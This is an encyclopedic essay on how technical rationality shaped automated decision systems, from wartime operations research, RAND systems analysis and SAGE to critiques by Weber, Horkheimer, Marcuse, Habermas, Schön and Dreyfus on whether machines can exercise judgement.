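# Technical rationality and the exclusion of human judgement in automated decision systems

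## Systems engineering and the first computers that took part in decisions

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or situation, or produces a score or recommendation used to make one. Banks use such systems to decide loan applications, hospitals to choose which patients to call first, and governments to rank would-be immigrants. Their designers have mostly relied on technical rationality, which treats a problem as choosing the most effective means to an end already stated in measurable terms. Since the 1960s critics have argued that this approach excludes judgement, which means deciding a particular case when no rule settles what is relevant, how to weigh it, or whether the question is the right one. They attribute this exclusion to the task description that designers must write in advance, because the computer can record and act on only what that description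 includes. Defenders reply that people often decide inconsistently and that simple formulas often do better.

The practice of describing a task by its objectives, variables and permitted actions predates most computers. It developed in military research that began in Britain shortly before the Second World War.

### From operations research to systems analysis

By late 1937 Britain had radar and the Hurricane fighter to defend against German bombers, but no dependable way of making them work together. After an air exercise in July 1938 gave disappointing results, A. P. Rowe, who led the radar work on the east coast, proposed research into how the whole arrangement operated, separate from research into the equipment. *Operations Research and Systems Analysis* (Miser, 1980) traces the term "operational research" to this proposal. Americans later changed it to "operations research". By the end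 of the war Britain, Canada and the United States had employed perhaps 700 scientists in this work.

These scientists watched an operation, built a theory of it, predicted what a change in tactics would do, and compared the prediction with the result. Some of the gains were large. *Operations Research*, a 1951 report by a National Research Council committee of scientists, describes a very short study of the depth at which air-dropped depth bombs exploded. The study predicted that a different depth setting would make anti-submarine aircraft five times as effective, and the forces achieved that increase. The geneticist Cecil Gordon reworked the Royal Air Force's maintenance norms and got substantially more flying hours each month from the same number of mechanics.

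The committee defined the field as the scientific study of the operations of large organisations, intended to give administrators a quantitative basis for decisions. It added that the main contribution was very often a new measure of performance, or a demonstration that the organisation needed one. The committee wanted businesses to adopt the method, but said that questions of taste, ethics and the choice of key staff would always require an executive's own judgement.

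In wartime the purpose of an operation was seldom in doubt. Purposes became less certain when analysts at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute that advised the US Air Force, began to compare weapons that would take years to develop. Nobody knew what the enemy would have by then, or exactly what the weapons would be for. Quade and Boucher (1968), in *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, explain that RAND called this wider work "systems analysis". They add that RAND's analysts extended it to national strategy around 1950, and that experienced military analysts in the Pentagon received it coolly. Systems analysis compares courses of action by modelling their costs and effects. A systems analyst may have to work out what the client ought to want, whereas an operations researcher usually knows what "more efficient" means in the case at hand.

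Quade (1965), in *Cost-Effectiveness*, a talk written for a Washington symposium, broke the method into five elements:

- The **objective** is what the decision-maker is trying to attain, together with some way of measuring how far a policy attains it.
- The **alternatives** are the possible means, which need not resemble one another. Shelters, anti-aircraft defences and the power to retaliate are all ways of protecting civilians from air attack.
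- The **costs** are the opportunities that an alternative rules out. Money measures most of them but not all. An analyst comparing ways to defeat guerrillas should count harm to bystanders as a cost, because it may recruit more guerrillas.
- The **model** is a simplified picture of the situation, anything from a set of equations to a verbal description, from which the analyst predicts the costs and effects of each alternative.
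- The **criterion** is the rule for ranking the alternatives, for example the lowest cost that meets a fixed requirement, or the greatest effect within a fixed budget.

Quade gave the example of a family buying a television. They know what they want and the shops have set out the alternatives, so they can estimate what each set will cost over five years, compare that with the quality of the colour, and pick the best buy. If the family instead has some extra money and wants to live better, they might choose among a third car, a piano and a country-club membership, and the hard part is deciding what they want. Quade reserved the term "systems analysis" for this broader problem.

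He acknowledged that the numbers left a lot out. Deterrence exists only in the enemy's mind, he noted, so analysts measured stand-ins such as the deaths a weapon could cause or the area of roof it could destroy. A weapon that could cause 50 per cent more casualties did not necessarily provide 50 per cent more deterrence, and might provide less. The method required judgement at every stage, from choosing the alternatives to interpreting the results, and the responsible official still had to make his own decision. The method's own teachers had listed these gaps before later critics emphasised them. Their safeguard was that an analysis only produced advice, which an official could reject.

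Systems engineering applied a similar outlook to building things. In a missile such as the Atlas, more range might mean less accuracy or a lighter weapon, and the engineers of each component could not settle such trade-offs alone. *Lost In Translation* (Haigh, 2002) describes the systems engineer as responsible for the "total system", trading one characteristic against another so that the whole worked as well as possible. This approach suited projects whose engineers could specify unambiguously in advance what the product had to do.

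### SAGE

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), the air-defence network of the United States and Canada, was the first large computer system to take part in decisions as they happened. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and operators at American radar stations still reported sightings by voice. In 1950 a committee under George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recommended a computerised replacement. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory designed it, and the computer manufacturer IBM built the machines. The total cost is usually estimated at about 8 billion dollars, a figure IBM repeats in its own history of the project.

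*Sage*, a late-1950s paper by three of the system's engineers, Everett, Zraket and Bennington, describes how a SAGE centre divided work between a computer with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes and more than a hundred Air Force personnel. Radars sent their readings to the computer over telephone lines. A program of 75,000 instructions combined the readings into a single map, calculated the position and speed of every aircraft, and redrew the operators' screens every two and a half seconds. It also guided interceptors and missiles towards their targets.

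Operators still made what the paper calls "tactical judgments", chiefly identifying aircraft and deciding whether to commit weapons against them. If an aircraft matched no flight plan, an operator could point a light gun at its mark on the screen. The computer then displayed the aircraft's height, speed and direction, along with several points where a fighter might intercept it, and helped select the weapon.

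Operators had to enter even these judgements through the computer. Each console accepted between 25 and 100 bits of information at a time, entered by push-button, so an operator acted by choosing among entries that the designers had provided. Voice telephones remained for other business. Some consoles had a second, smaller screen, used among other things to show an operator why the computer had rejected his action. The authors mention this display in passing, as a convenience, and give no sign that operators found it a constraint. It is nonetheless an early case of software enforcing its designers' description of a job on the person doing it.

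SAGE reached full operation in 1963. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* notes that by then the main threat had moved from aircraft to missiles, which the network could not handle. SAGE stayed in service until January 1984.

### The System Development Corporation

The organisation that wrote SAGE's programs began as a psychology experiment. In 1950 John Kennedy, a psychologist advising RAND, proposed to study how groups behave under stress when they work with machines. His team built a copy of an air-defence station at the back of a billiard hall in Santa Monica, California, and in June 1952 put 28 college students in charge of it. The students coped however hard the researchers made the simulated attacks. Baum, a long-serving employee, reports in the company history *The System Builders* that they outdid the Air Force crews the researchers had watched in the field. The comparison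 was hardly controlled, but a further trial with Air Force crews also showed marked improvement. The researchers credited their method of training a whole team together under rising pressure and telling it the results at once. The Air Force bought the training programme for 150 radar sites.

RAND therefore had people who knew both air defence and computers when the Air Force needed someone to program SAGE. At a meeting in April 1955, M. O. Kappler, representing RAND, agreed on the spot to take the work. He recalled that RAND then employed about 25 good programmers, more than a tenth of those in the country. The work soon grew too large for RAND, which split off the division as a separate nonprofit company, the System Development Corporation (SDC). SDC started work in December 1957 with 1,800 employees and by 1959 had more than 800 programmers on SAGE alone.

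SDC programmed the machines and trained the crews who used them, using simulated air battles. By 1959 its human-factors department, which dealt with how people and machines work together, employed 110 psychologists with doctorates. Robert Boguslaw, one of SDC's early teachers, founded the company's school for training specialists and later wrote one of the first critiques of how system designers think.

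### Into business and civil government

At a conference SDC held in 1959, Kappler, by then its president, told visiting managers that the company had learned to build aids for military decisions and that similar methods should work for business problems. Haigh, who found the transcripts, shows that the managers had doubts. H. Ford Dickie of General Electric wanted smaller projects with quicker results. Warren Alberts of United Airlines compared a company to a missile whose managers ride on board and whose target nobody ever sees. He thought "control" was the wrong word for what a computer should give a manager, and preferred "information".

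Through the 1960s, consultants and computer makers promoted a single "total system" that would cover a whole company, from payroll to the boardroom, but according to Haigh, no firm managed to build one. Narrower systems were more successful. One was Sabre, the first online airline reservation system, which IBM traces to its work on SAGE.

Civil government adopted the analysis more than the machinery. In 1961 Charles Hitch left RAND to become comptroller of the US Defense Department, where he introduced a way of budgeting that tied planned spending to stated objectives and used systems analysis to compare programmes. President Johnson called it revolutionary and in 1965 ordered every federal department and agency to adopt it. In the same period, California hired aerospace companies to study problems such as crime and waste. Some promoters of systems analysis grew more careful with experience.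 In *Analysis for Public Policy Decisions*, Quade (1972) still thought systems analysis very helpful for public problems but warned that analysts could not work as they had in the aerospace industry or the Defense Department.

An analysis of this kind informs an official about a single large decision. Computers were better suited to the thousands of small decisions that offices also make, such as whether to pay a claim or grant a licence. In *Post-Industrial Engineering*, a history of computing and office work, Mamo (2011) argues that artificial intelligence grew out of attempts to automate routine decisions in large organisations.

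### The parts of an automated decision system

An automated system for loan applications, for example, contains the form the applicant fills in, the record with other lenders that the bank adds, and the software that returns an answer.

The **representation** is the set of facts about a case that the system can both record and use. Here it might consist of income, existing debts, missed payments, and the size and length of the loan. If the bank scans the applicant's covering letter into the file but no program reads it, the letter is outside the representation because the system has recorded it but can't use it.

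The **action set** is the list of outcomes the system allows. A simple system for a lender might approve an application, refuse it, or refer it to staff. It cannot offer a smaller loan unless somebody has added that option.

The **objective** is the quantity that the system is built to maximise or minimise. Say the bank wants the highest expected profit. It earns 1,000 dollars if this borrower repays and loses 6,000 if she defaults. If p is the probability of default, the expected profit from approving is

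(1 − p) × 1,000 − p × 6,000.

The expected profit is positive when p is below 1,000/7,000, or about 14 per cent. The system therefore approves an applicant with a 10 per cent risk, who brings an expected profit of 300 dollars, and refuses one with a 20 per cent risk, on whom the bank expects to lose 400. The bank might send everyone between 12 and 16 per cent to a loan officer. A different objective can lead to different decisions on the same facts. Software that minimised the number of defaults would refuse everybody, because only people with loans can default.

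SAGE had the same parts. Its representation covered aircraft tracks, flight plans, weather and the state of the weapons. Its action set consisted of the inputs its consoles accepted, and its calculations were meant to find the most effective use of fighters and missiles.

### Three kinds of system

Automated decision systems differ in where the step from facts to outcome comes from.

In a system of **written rules**, people set out the conditions themselves, for example "refuse if debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income". Anyone with the rules and the facts can work out the answer by hand. Canada's Express Entry system uses a published table to rank skilled workers who want to immigrate, with points for age, education, language and work experience. The government invites those with the highest totals to apply for permanent residence. In March 2025 the immigration department removed the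 50 or 200 points given for a job offer, and candidates who had relied on them fell in the ranking.

A **statistical score** uses weights calculated from past cases. A bank, for example, gives a computer the records of old loans, including which borrowers defaulted, and the computer finds the weights that best predict default, so nobody decides in advance how much a missed payment should count. In 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs was using such a score in its REACH VET programme, which searches health records each month for the patients at highest estimated risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them.

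A **language model** is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that can read documents and write replies in ordinary language. A lender could give one the applicant's letter and bank statements and ask for a summary or a recommendation. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, gave its staff a language model called Elsa. The uses the agency listed for Elsa included summarising reports of side effects and identifying which sites to inspect first.

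A single bank may well combine all three. A language model could copy an applicant's income from her payslips, a statistical score could estimate her risk, and a written rule could disqualify her for being under eighteen, whatever her score.

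## What technical rationality means

The idea behind the term comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920, Weber distinguished instrumentally rational action from value-rational action. People act in an instrumentally rational way when they use their expectations of how things and other people are likely to behave to get what they want. They act in a value-rational way when they do something because they believe it is right, beautiful or holy in itself, whatever its chances of success. A shopkeeper acts instrumentally when he gives correct change so that customers will come back, but he acts on a value when he gives it to a tourist he will never see again because he thinks cheating is wrong. Weber noticed that the more absolute a person's value is, the more irrational his conduct looks by instrumental standards, since he gives less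 thought to the consequences.

Weber's instrumental actor can compare ends as well as means, and may give up an end that requires too much sacrifice. Weber used the word "technical" only for questions about the best means to a given end. Technical rationality is this narrower kind of reasoning, applied to an end stated in measurable terms. "The cheapest bridge that will carry 40-tonne lorries for a hundred years" is such an end because an engineer can check any design against it, whereas "a safe bridge" is too vague.

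The economist Amartya Sen gave an extreme example in *Rationality and Freedom* (2002). A man is cutting off his toes with a blunt knife, and an adviser who considers the means but not the end recommends a sharper one.

### A bridge's steel and a bridge's route

Suppose a city is replacing a road bridge and its engineers have to choose the steel. They know the span, the loads and the climate, and a design code specifies how strong the steel must be. Two steels meet the code. Ordinary steel costs 4 million dollars and needs repainting after 25, 50 and 75 years, at 1 million each time. Weathering steel, which forms a tight layer of rust that protects the metal beneath, costs 4.8 million and needs no paint. Over a century the ordinary steel costs 7 million, so the engineers choose weathering steel.

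This is close to a pure case of technical rationality, but a question of value remains in it. Economists usually discount future costs, which means counting a dollar spent later as less than a dollar spent now. If the discount rate is r, the ordinary steel costs

4 + 1/(1 + r)^25 + 1/(1 + r)^50 + 1/(1 + r)^75 million dollars.

At 1 per cent a year this comes to about 5.9 million, and weathering steel is still cheaper. At 5 per cent it comes to about 4.4 million, and ordinary steel is cheaper. How much to care about the people who will pay for the painting in fifty years is partly an ethical question, which engineers cannot settle by testing the metal. They can usually ignore it because their client or a finance ministry has already set the rate.

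Now suppose the city has not yet built the bridge and must decide where to put it. Two routes cost the same to build. For the northern route, the city must demolish 60 houses. The southern route spares them but adds two minutes to each crossing. With 20,000 crossings a day, the northern route saves drivers about 243,000 hours a year. If an hour is worth 10 dollars, the saving over thirty years is 73 million dollars, while buying the houses at market prices costs 18 million.

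The northern route costs less at market prices, but those prices leave out what tenants lose, and what the neighbours lose if the local school closes. An analyst can put a dollar value on those losses and include them. The northern route saves about 1.2 million dollars for each house demolished, so anyone who values the full loss per house above that figure will prefer the southern route. The choice of route therefore depends on the value chosen. Some residents will refuse to name a value, and others will ask whether the city needs the bridge at all. The people arguing over the route lack the agreed goal and measure that the engineers had when choosing the steel.

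### From a way of reasoning to a description of society

The Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists, most of whom fled the Nazis, criticised this kind of reasoning. In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) argued that people had once expected reason to determine which ends were worth pursuing and to supply norms that bound everyone. By his own time, he argued, it merely coordinated means with whatever ends individuals happened to have. In an earlier essay, *The End of Reason*, he had described this reduced form of reason as "the optimum adaptation of means to ends", as necessary in war as in business. He thought it was losing the power to discover anything new, and compared it to a razor blade sharpened too often. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum later used Horkheimer's phrase "instrumental reason" when arguing against handing certain decisions to machines.

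Horkheimer's complaint holds only if reason could once judge ends. Weber thought science could not settle conflicts between ultimate values, and a reader who agrees with him may think that reason never had this ability and that people have only stopped believing it did.

Marcuse (1941), in *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, argued that machine industry had changed what people counted as rational. In the older liberal ideal, a rational person thought for himself and rejected whatever he could not justify, including the rules of his own society. In a large industrial organisation, a rational person fitted in efficiently, and was free only to choose the best means to "a goal which he did not set".

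Marcuse gives the example of a man driving to a distant place. He picks his route from a highway map, on which towns, lakes and mountains appear as obstacles to go round. Road signs give him instructions, even to admire the scenery, and the builders have put parking spaces where the view is best. All this is for his benefit, and anyone who insisted on ignoring it would look like a crank. Marcuse worried that people who obey because it makes sense to do so stop noticing that they have given up any freedom.

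He called the older attitude "critical rationality" and did not think it wholly opposed to technological rationality. He wrote that the claim that everyone has inalienable rights began as a criticism of society, but that people often used it later to defend efficiency and concentrated power. He also did not think technology had to serve tyranny. Nazi Germany was his example of efficiency used for terror, but he expected standardised work to make jobs more interchangeable, which would weaken the case for hierarchy.

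Marcuse was gloomier by 1964. In *One-Dimensional Man* he wrote that "technological rationality has become political rationality", meaning that productivity and growth now kept society stable by absorbing or repelling every alternative. One of his examples came from a study of workers' complaints at the Hawthorne Works, an American factory. When a worker said that his piece rates were too low, the researchers interviewed him, learned that his wife was in hospital, and interpreted the complaint as a worry about doctors' bills. This replaced a general claim about wages, which concerned everyone on the same rates, with one man's problem that a manager could do something about.

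The Hawthorne case is better evidence than the highway example because readers can compare what the worker said with how the researchers interpreted it. Marcuse gives no way of telling whether the driver is contented or dominated. If contentment counts as a sign of submission, even a large number of satisfied drivers would not be evidence against his claim.

Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the school, distinguished more clearly between technical and practical questions in *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968), an essay dedicated to Marcuse on his seventieth birthday. Technical questions concern how to bring about a result, and people answer them by finding out what works. Practical questions concern which rules and aims people should live by together, and people can answer them only by talking to one another. Habermas thought that Western governments had come to see their main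 business as keeping the economy stable and growing. Voters could still choose between rival teams of leaders, but had little occasion to discuss what the growth was for. He regarded technology as a project of the whole human species and rejected Marcuse's hope for a different kind of science. In his view, the harm came from applying technical standards to practical questions, not from technical reasoning itself.

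Donald Schön, who taught at MIT, used the term for something more modest in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). By "Technical Rationality" he meant the theory that professional knowledge consists of applying scientific theory and technique to solve problems, as doctors, engineers and planners were supposed to do. Professional schools accordingly taught basic science first, then applied science, then practice. Schön objected that practitioners usually start with a confused situation and have to decide what the problem is, a step he called "problem setting". In his example, planners who have decided which road to build may well have a technical problem, but making that decision involves a mix of geography, money and politics. If the finished road unexpectedly destroys a neighbourhood, the planners face another confused situation.

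Policy scholars still use the term in something like these later senses. In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) contrasts a technical rationality of policymaking with a deliberative one. He recommends deliberation to governments working out how to respond to AI, because the problem is complex, ambiguous and contested. In his scheme, participants set the rules and procedures, argue over what the technology means for people, and reach a decision that somebody is accountable for.

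Horkheimer and Marcuse described a whole civilisation, Habermas described a way of governing, and Schön described a theory of professional work. Each account could be right or wrong independently of the others. An engineer can use technical rationality to choose a steel without living in the society Marcuse described, and Schön could be right about planners even if Marcuse was wrong about drivers.

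### The argument they share

Much of this work nonetheless relies on an argument that fits into three lines:

1. Technical reasoning needs an end that somebody has fixed in advance.
2. People dispute the ends of public policy, and discover some of them only while acting.
3. Therefore, officials who treat a question of public policy as technical settle its ends without debate.

### Whether the ends must come first

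The final calculation needs a fixed end, since a computer cannot rank the two bridge routes until somebody supplies a measure. Without one, analysts can still reject a third route that costs more, takes longer and destroys more houses than the northern route, whatever anyone thinks a house is worth. Economists say that the northern route "dominates" the third. But dominance cannot rank the northern route against the southern, because each is better in one respect and worse in another.

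Charles Hitch, the RAND economist who later took systems analysis to the Pentagon, denied that analysts waited to be given their objectives. The sociologist Ida Hoos, in *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems* (1967), reports him saying that RAND had never undertaken a major study with satisfactory objectives at the start, and that he saw learning about objectives as the purpose of the work. Hitch argued in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960) that ends and means form a hierarchy with no essential difference between its levels. A new air base is an end for the people who build it and a means for the air force that will use it. An analyst who asks what the base is for has moved up a level but, on Hitch's view, is still doing the same job.

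Quade and Boucher describe a study in which this happened. For the fiscal year 1952 Congress authorised about 3.5 billion dollars for air bases, roughly half of it to be spent overseas, and RAND set out to find the lowest-cost way to acquire, build and maintain the foreign bases. The analyst, Albert Wohlstetter, thought about the question for months and concluded that it was the wrong one, because the choice of bases would also affect the cost and destructive power of the whole bomber force. He then led a broader study, which contributed to an Air Force decision to keep the bombers in the United States and use foreign bases only for refuelling and restaging. An Air Force committee later estimated that this had saved more than a billion dollars in construction. By then the saving was secondary, because the study's main aim had become making the bombers less vulnerable to attack.

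Quade and Boucher go further and say that workable objectives more often result from the available opportunities than the other way round. In their example, a near-perfect system for watching an enemy in peacetime might make a disarming first strike "an objective worth considering". Analysts who discover their objectives as they work may therefore arrive at ones that the public would want to debate.

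The air-base study is good evidence that RAND's analysts could question an objective, though ordinary practice was apparently worse. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that operations researchers seemed to adopt the first plausible criterion that came to mind. Wohlstetter used judgement when he changed the question, since he was not choosing the most effective means to a measured end. He and his team then went back to calculating. Hitch's reply therefore shows that good systems analysis contained more than technical rationality, which is compatible with the critics' first premise. Hoos answered Hitch that the analyst's choice of objective shapes the alternatives and variables he studies, and that deciding whose costs and benefits count is a matter of interpretation.

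In the ideal account of rational choice, a decision-maker lists every possible action, identifies all the consequences of each, and takes the action whose consequences he prefers. *Ends and Means in Planning* (Banfield, 1959) sets out this account and adds that nobody can follow it perfectly, because the possible actions may be infinite. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, made that limit the centre of his theory of "bounded rationality". People lack the time, knowledge and computing power to find the best option, so they set a standard and accept the first option that meets it. City planners might look for a route that costs less than 50 million dollars and destroys fewer than 20 houses, and relax one of the limits if they find nothing.

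Simon's theory allows some learning, since planners who relax a limit are revising their ends in light of what they have found. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) he argued that even an architect designing a house works through a series of small, well-defined problems, and recalls further requirements as the design proceeds. He saw no reason a computer could not work the same way. But he did not expect reason to supply the ultimate ends. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983) he called it "a gun for hire", which can serve any goal, good or bad. Horkheimer described modern reason in much the same way, but Simon did not think reason had ever been anything more.

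### Whether public ends are disputed and partly discovered

Some public ends are hardly in dispute. Nearly everyone wants drinking water free of cholera, so a waterworks can treat the chlorine dose as a largely technical matter. The critics' second premise applies better to choices like the bridge's route, where some people gain at others' expense.

Even an organisation with a clear mission can have conflicting objectives. *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958), a RAND paper, looks back at decisions about the B-36, an American intercontinental bomber. It describes the Air Force's stated objectives as multiple, rapidly changing and partly in conflict, with some serving only as hedges.

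Experiments suggest that individuals do not fully know their own ends either. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people to list their objectives for a personally important decision, then showed them a longer list of possible objectives. In three studies, participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. The longer list may have given them some of these objectives rather than reminded them. The result also partly supports defenders of technical methods, because if a checklist can recover so many missing objectives, people do not always have to act before they can find out what they want. But a checklist can't help with an end that nobody has thought of yet, such as saving a neighbourhood that no one expected a road to destroy.

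### Whether treating a question as technical prevents debate

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. A city council could argue about the bridge for a year, vote for the southern route, and only then give its engineers a technical problem. Writing an objective down can even make debate easier. Canada's published points table let would-be immigrants see how many points a job offer earned, and they could object when the government removed those points. An immigration officer who relied on personal impressions would have given them much less to argue with. The critics must also show, case by case, that officials tend to pass off a choice of ends as expertise.

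A debate held beforehand also can't take account of what people discover later, so someone has to be able to reopen the question. Wohlstetter could go back to his client with a better question, but software that scores loan applications keeps the same objective until someone rewrites it.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that people should try to agree on their ends. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) he pointed out that liberals and conservatives in Congress had agreed to extend old-age insurance for different reasons. Liberals wanted to strengthen federal welfare programmes, and conservatives wanted to reduce union demands for private pensions. If they had needed to agree on a purpose first, they might have passed nothing. *What Is a Rational Choice* reports that theorists of Lindblom's school made the same complaint about the budgeting system Hitch had introduced.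 They said it caused useless friction by seeking explicit consensus on final objectives when bargaining over means would have been enough. The article answers that any method that looks at the results of public action as well as the costs has this drawback.

Lindblom's objection counts against Habermas, who wanted people to discuss their ends openly, as much as against Hitch. It also poses a problem for automation. Legislators can write a bargain like the one over old-age insurance into eligibility rules without stating its purpose, but they could not do the same with a statistical score, because someone has to specify what the score predicts.

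The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, a former student of Marcuse, accepts much of the critique but thinks it points to a remedy. In *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, he finds two arguments mixed together in Marcuse's work. One, which comes from Marx, is that capitalism has adapted technology to its own needs, so a different society could use it to benefit everyone. The other is that technical reason serves domination by nature, which would make reform pointless. Feenberg's own work develops the Marxist argument. He argues that technical requirements alone seldom determine a design, so whoever chooses the design also decides some question of value.

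One of Feenberg's examples is the steamboat boiler. In the first half of the nineteenth century, boilers kept bursting on American rivers. Engineers knew that thicker walls and safety valves would help, but shipowners did not want to pay for them. Congress finally imposed safety rules in 1852. Engineers came to see the new standards as part of what makes a proper boiler, and nobody now thinks of a thick wall as a sacrifice of efficiency for ethics. Feenberg argues that citizens can change the values in other technologies in the same way without giving up technical reasoning.

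This means that excluding debate is a common but correctable failing of technical work, rather than a necessary result of it. To correct it, people must know what a design has decided for them and have some power to object. Everyone on the river could see when a steamboat boiler burst, and safety rules still took decades. An applicant refused by a bank's software may never learn what the software was built to maximise.

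## What human judgement is and whether machines have it

People who say that computers cannot exercise judgement may mean any of five abilities. A machine could have only some of them, and evidence about one may not be evidence about the others.

### Five abilities called judgement

One kind of human judgement is the ability to apply a general rule to a particular case. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle considers a law against wounding people with iron. A man wearing an iron ring hits somebody, and the wording of the law covers him, although the lawmaker was surely thinking of swords. Aristotle called correcting the law in such cases "equity". He thought a judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had known the facts.

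Lawmakers could add an exception for rings, but then a judge would have to decide whether an iron knuckleduster counts as a ring. Immanuel Kant made the general point in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Anyone using a rule must recognise that the case at hand is one it covers. A second rule could explain how to recognise such cases, but someone would then have to recognise when that rule applies, and so on without end. At some point a person has to apply a rule without another rule to guide them. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from instruction. He added that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them.

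Other writers mean skilled perception by judgement. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, observed that people can pick out one face among thousands without being able to say how. He called this tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". He also gave the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip to one side steers towards that side, and the sharpness of the curve she needs is proportional to the angle of her tilt divided by the square of her speed. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

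Judgement can also mean seeing what is relevant. Suppose a loan officer reads that the town's largest factory is closing, and her next applicant runs the café across the road from it. She may realise that the closure matters for this loan, even though factories appear nowhere on the application form.

Weighing values that have no common measure is a different problem, because it remains even when all the facts are known. A councillor who can fund either a hospice or a music school might think neither is the better choice. If the two were exactly equal in value, adding a piano to the plans for the music school would make it the better choice. Many people in her position would still think neither was better, which suggests that the two options do not lie on a single scale. A sceptic can reply that they do and that she is merely unsure where they fall on it, but she has to choose in either case.

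Finally, a person may reject the question as posed. Albert Wohlstetter did this at RAND when he decided that finding the cheapest foreign air bases was the wrong problem.

### Dreyfus's argument

The best-known argument that computers cannot do these things also came out of RAND. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, through a brother who worked there on computers, to evaluate the artificial intelligence research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), begins with four predictions that Simon made in 1957. Simon expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. In 1960 the chess program that Newell and Simon had helped to write lost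 to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

Dreyfus found a similar pattern in translation and problem solving, where early success had led to confident forecasts and then to little progress. He thought that the difficulty was one of principle. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A digital computer can work only on separate, unambiguous items of data, and only by explicit rules.
2. In everyday life, the facts that might matter to a decision are too numerous to list. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past results, but the race may turn on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish. One that left some out would sometimes miss the fact that mattered.
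3. A program that picked out the relevant facts would need a rule for doing so. What is relevant depends on the goal, and people often discover their goals only while working on the problem. The programmer must therefore make the selection himself or write another program to make it, which faces the same difficulty.
4. The meaning of each item depends on its context, which consists of other items whose meanings depend on context too. Whether a chess piece is in danger depends partly on whether a forced mate is possible, and working that out involves asking which pieces are in danger. A program that had to define everything exactly before it began would go round in a circle.
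5. People avoid these traps because they keep many facts at the fringe of consciousness, tolerate ambiguity, and see what is essential without searching through everything else.
6. Therefore digital computers cannot match people in open-ended activities such as ordinary conversation.

Dreyfus conceded that if the bettor and the machine both kept to the ordinary facts about horses, the machine might do better than an average handicapper. He also accepted that a computer could in principle simulate a brain by solving equations for its physics and chemistry, though nobody knew the equations and the calculation would take far too long. The racing example proves less than he wanted. It shows that a program will sometimes miss a decisive fact, but not that a person will miss fewer, since most people at the track have not heard about the allergy either.

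In a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus traced the researchers' confidence to four assumptions:

- The **biological** assumption is that the brain processes information in on-off steps, as a digital computer does.
- The **psychological** assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to bits of information, even when people are unaware of it.
- The **epistemological** assumption is that people could in principle express all knowledge in formal rules.
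- The **ontological** assumption is that the world consists of facts that are independent of one another and mean the same in every situation.

Hubert Dreyfus thought the evidence from neuroscience went against the biological assumption. He saw the other three assumptions as philosophical claims that researchers had treated as obvious.

Dreyfus argued against the epistemological assumption with a version of Kant's regress that he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein. Rules for using a language need further rules for recognising the situations in which they apply. For people the regress stops when the meaning of a rule is obvious in the situation they are in, while for a computer it stops at data that need no interpretation, such as the holes in a punched card. Dreyfus gave the example of "The idea is in the pen", a remark somebody might make when discussing promising authors. A listener understands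 it at once, but a program with rules about what fits inside a playpen or a fountain pen could only reject the sentence or guess.

### Which premises apply to learned systems

Most of the programs Dreyfus examined followed rules that people had written. He set aside research on neural networks, which learn from examples, because it had "produced no interesting results". Language models and most image recognition systems now use neural networks.

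A neural network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through further layers until it produces an output. During training, a computer compares this output with the right answer and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples, so nobody has to write down which features of a face, or which words in a letter, should count.

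The premise that a programmer must supply the rules of relevance therefore does not apply here. The computer still follows explicit rules, but they are rules of arithmetic, not rules about faces. Dreyfus drew a similar distinction when he argued that a computer solving the equations that describe a brain would not be processing the same information as the brain.

The regress and the circle lose much of their force for the same reason. A trained network responds to a new case as it learned to respond to similar ones, without applying a rule about similarity. A language model interprets each word in light of the others, so it doesn't have to fix the meaning of one before processing the next, and current models handle the idea in the pen without difficulty. Dreyfus wrote that people learn open-ended activities from examples. Kant called examples the go-cart of judgement, meaning the frame that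 supports a toddler learning to walk. Networks also learn from examples, although they need far more of them.

Two of Dreyfus's points still apply. A network can use only the information that reaches it, so one that predicts horse races cannot take account of a jockey's quarrel that nobody has recorded. And people must choose what counts as an error before training begins, although they may discover only later what they wanted. Dreyfus also held that intelligent behaviour depends on having a body. Language models have no body, and their success is evidence against the strongest version of that view.

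### Cantwell Smith on reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith of the University of Toronto agreed that neural networks had overcome a serious fault in older AI, the assumption that the world consists of separate, well-defined objects. He compared the real world to a group of islands, whose number depends on how small an outcrop one counts. Networks handle this sort of detail better because they combine many weak clues, but Smith thought they were still only "reckoning".

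Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), a blog review, quotes Smith's definitions of reckoning and judgement. A system that reckons manipulates representations in ways that make sense to people, but does not understand what the representations are about. A system with judgement knows the difference between appearance and reality, and cares about it. When its picture of the world turns out to be wrong, it "defers" to the world. Smith also wanted "judgement" to keep its everyday associations with wisdom, prudence and even virtue.

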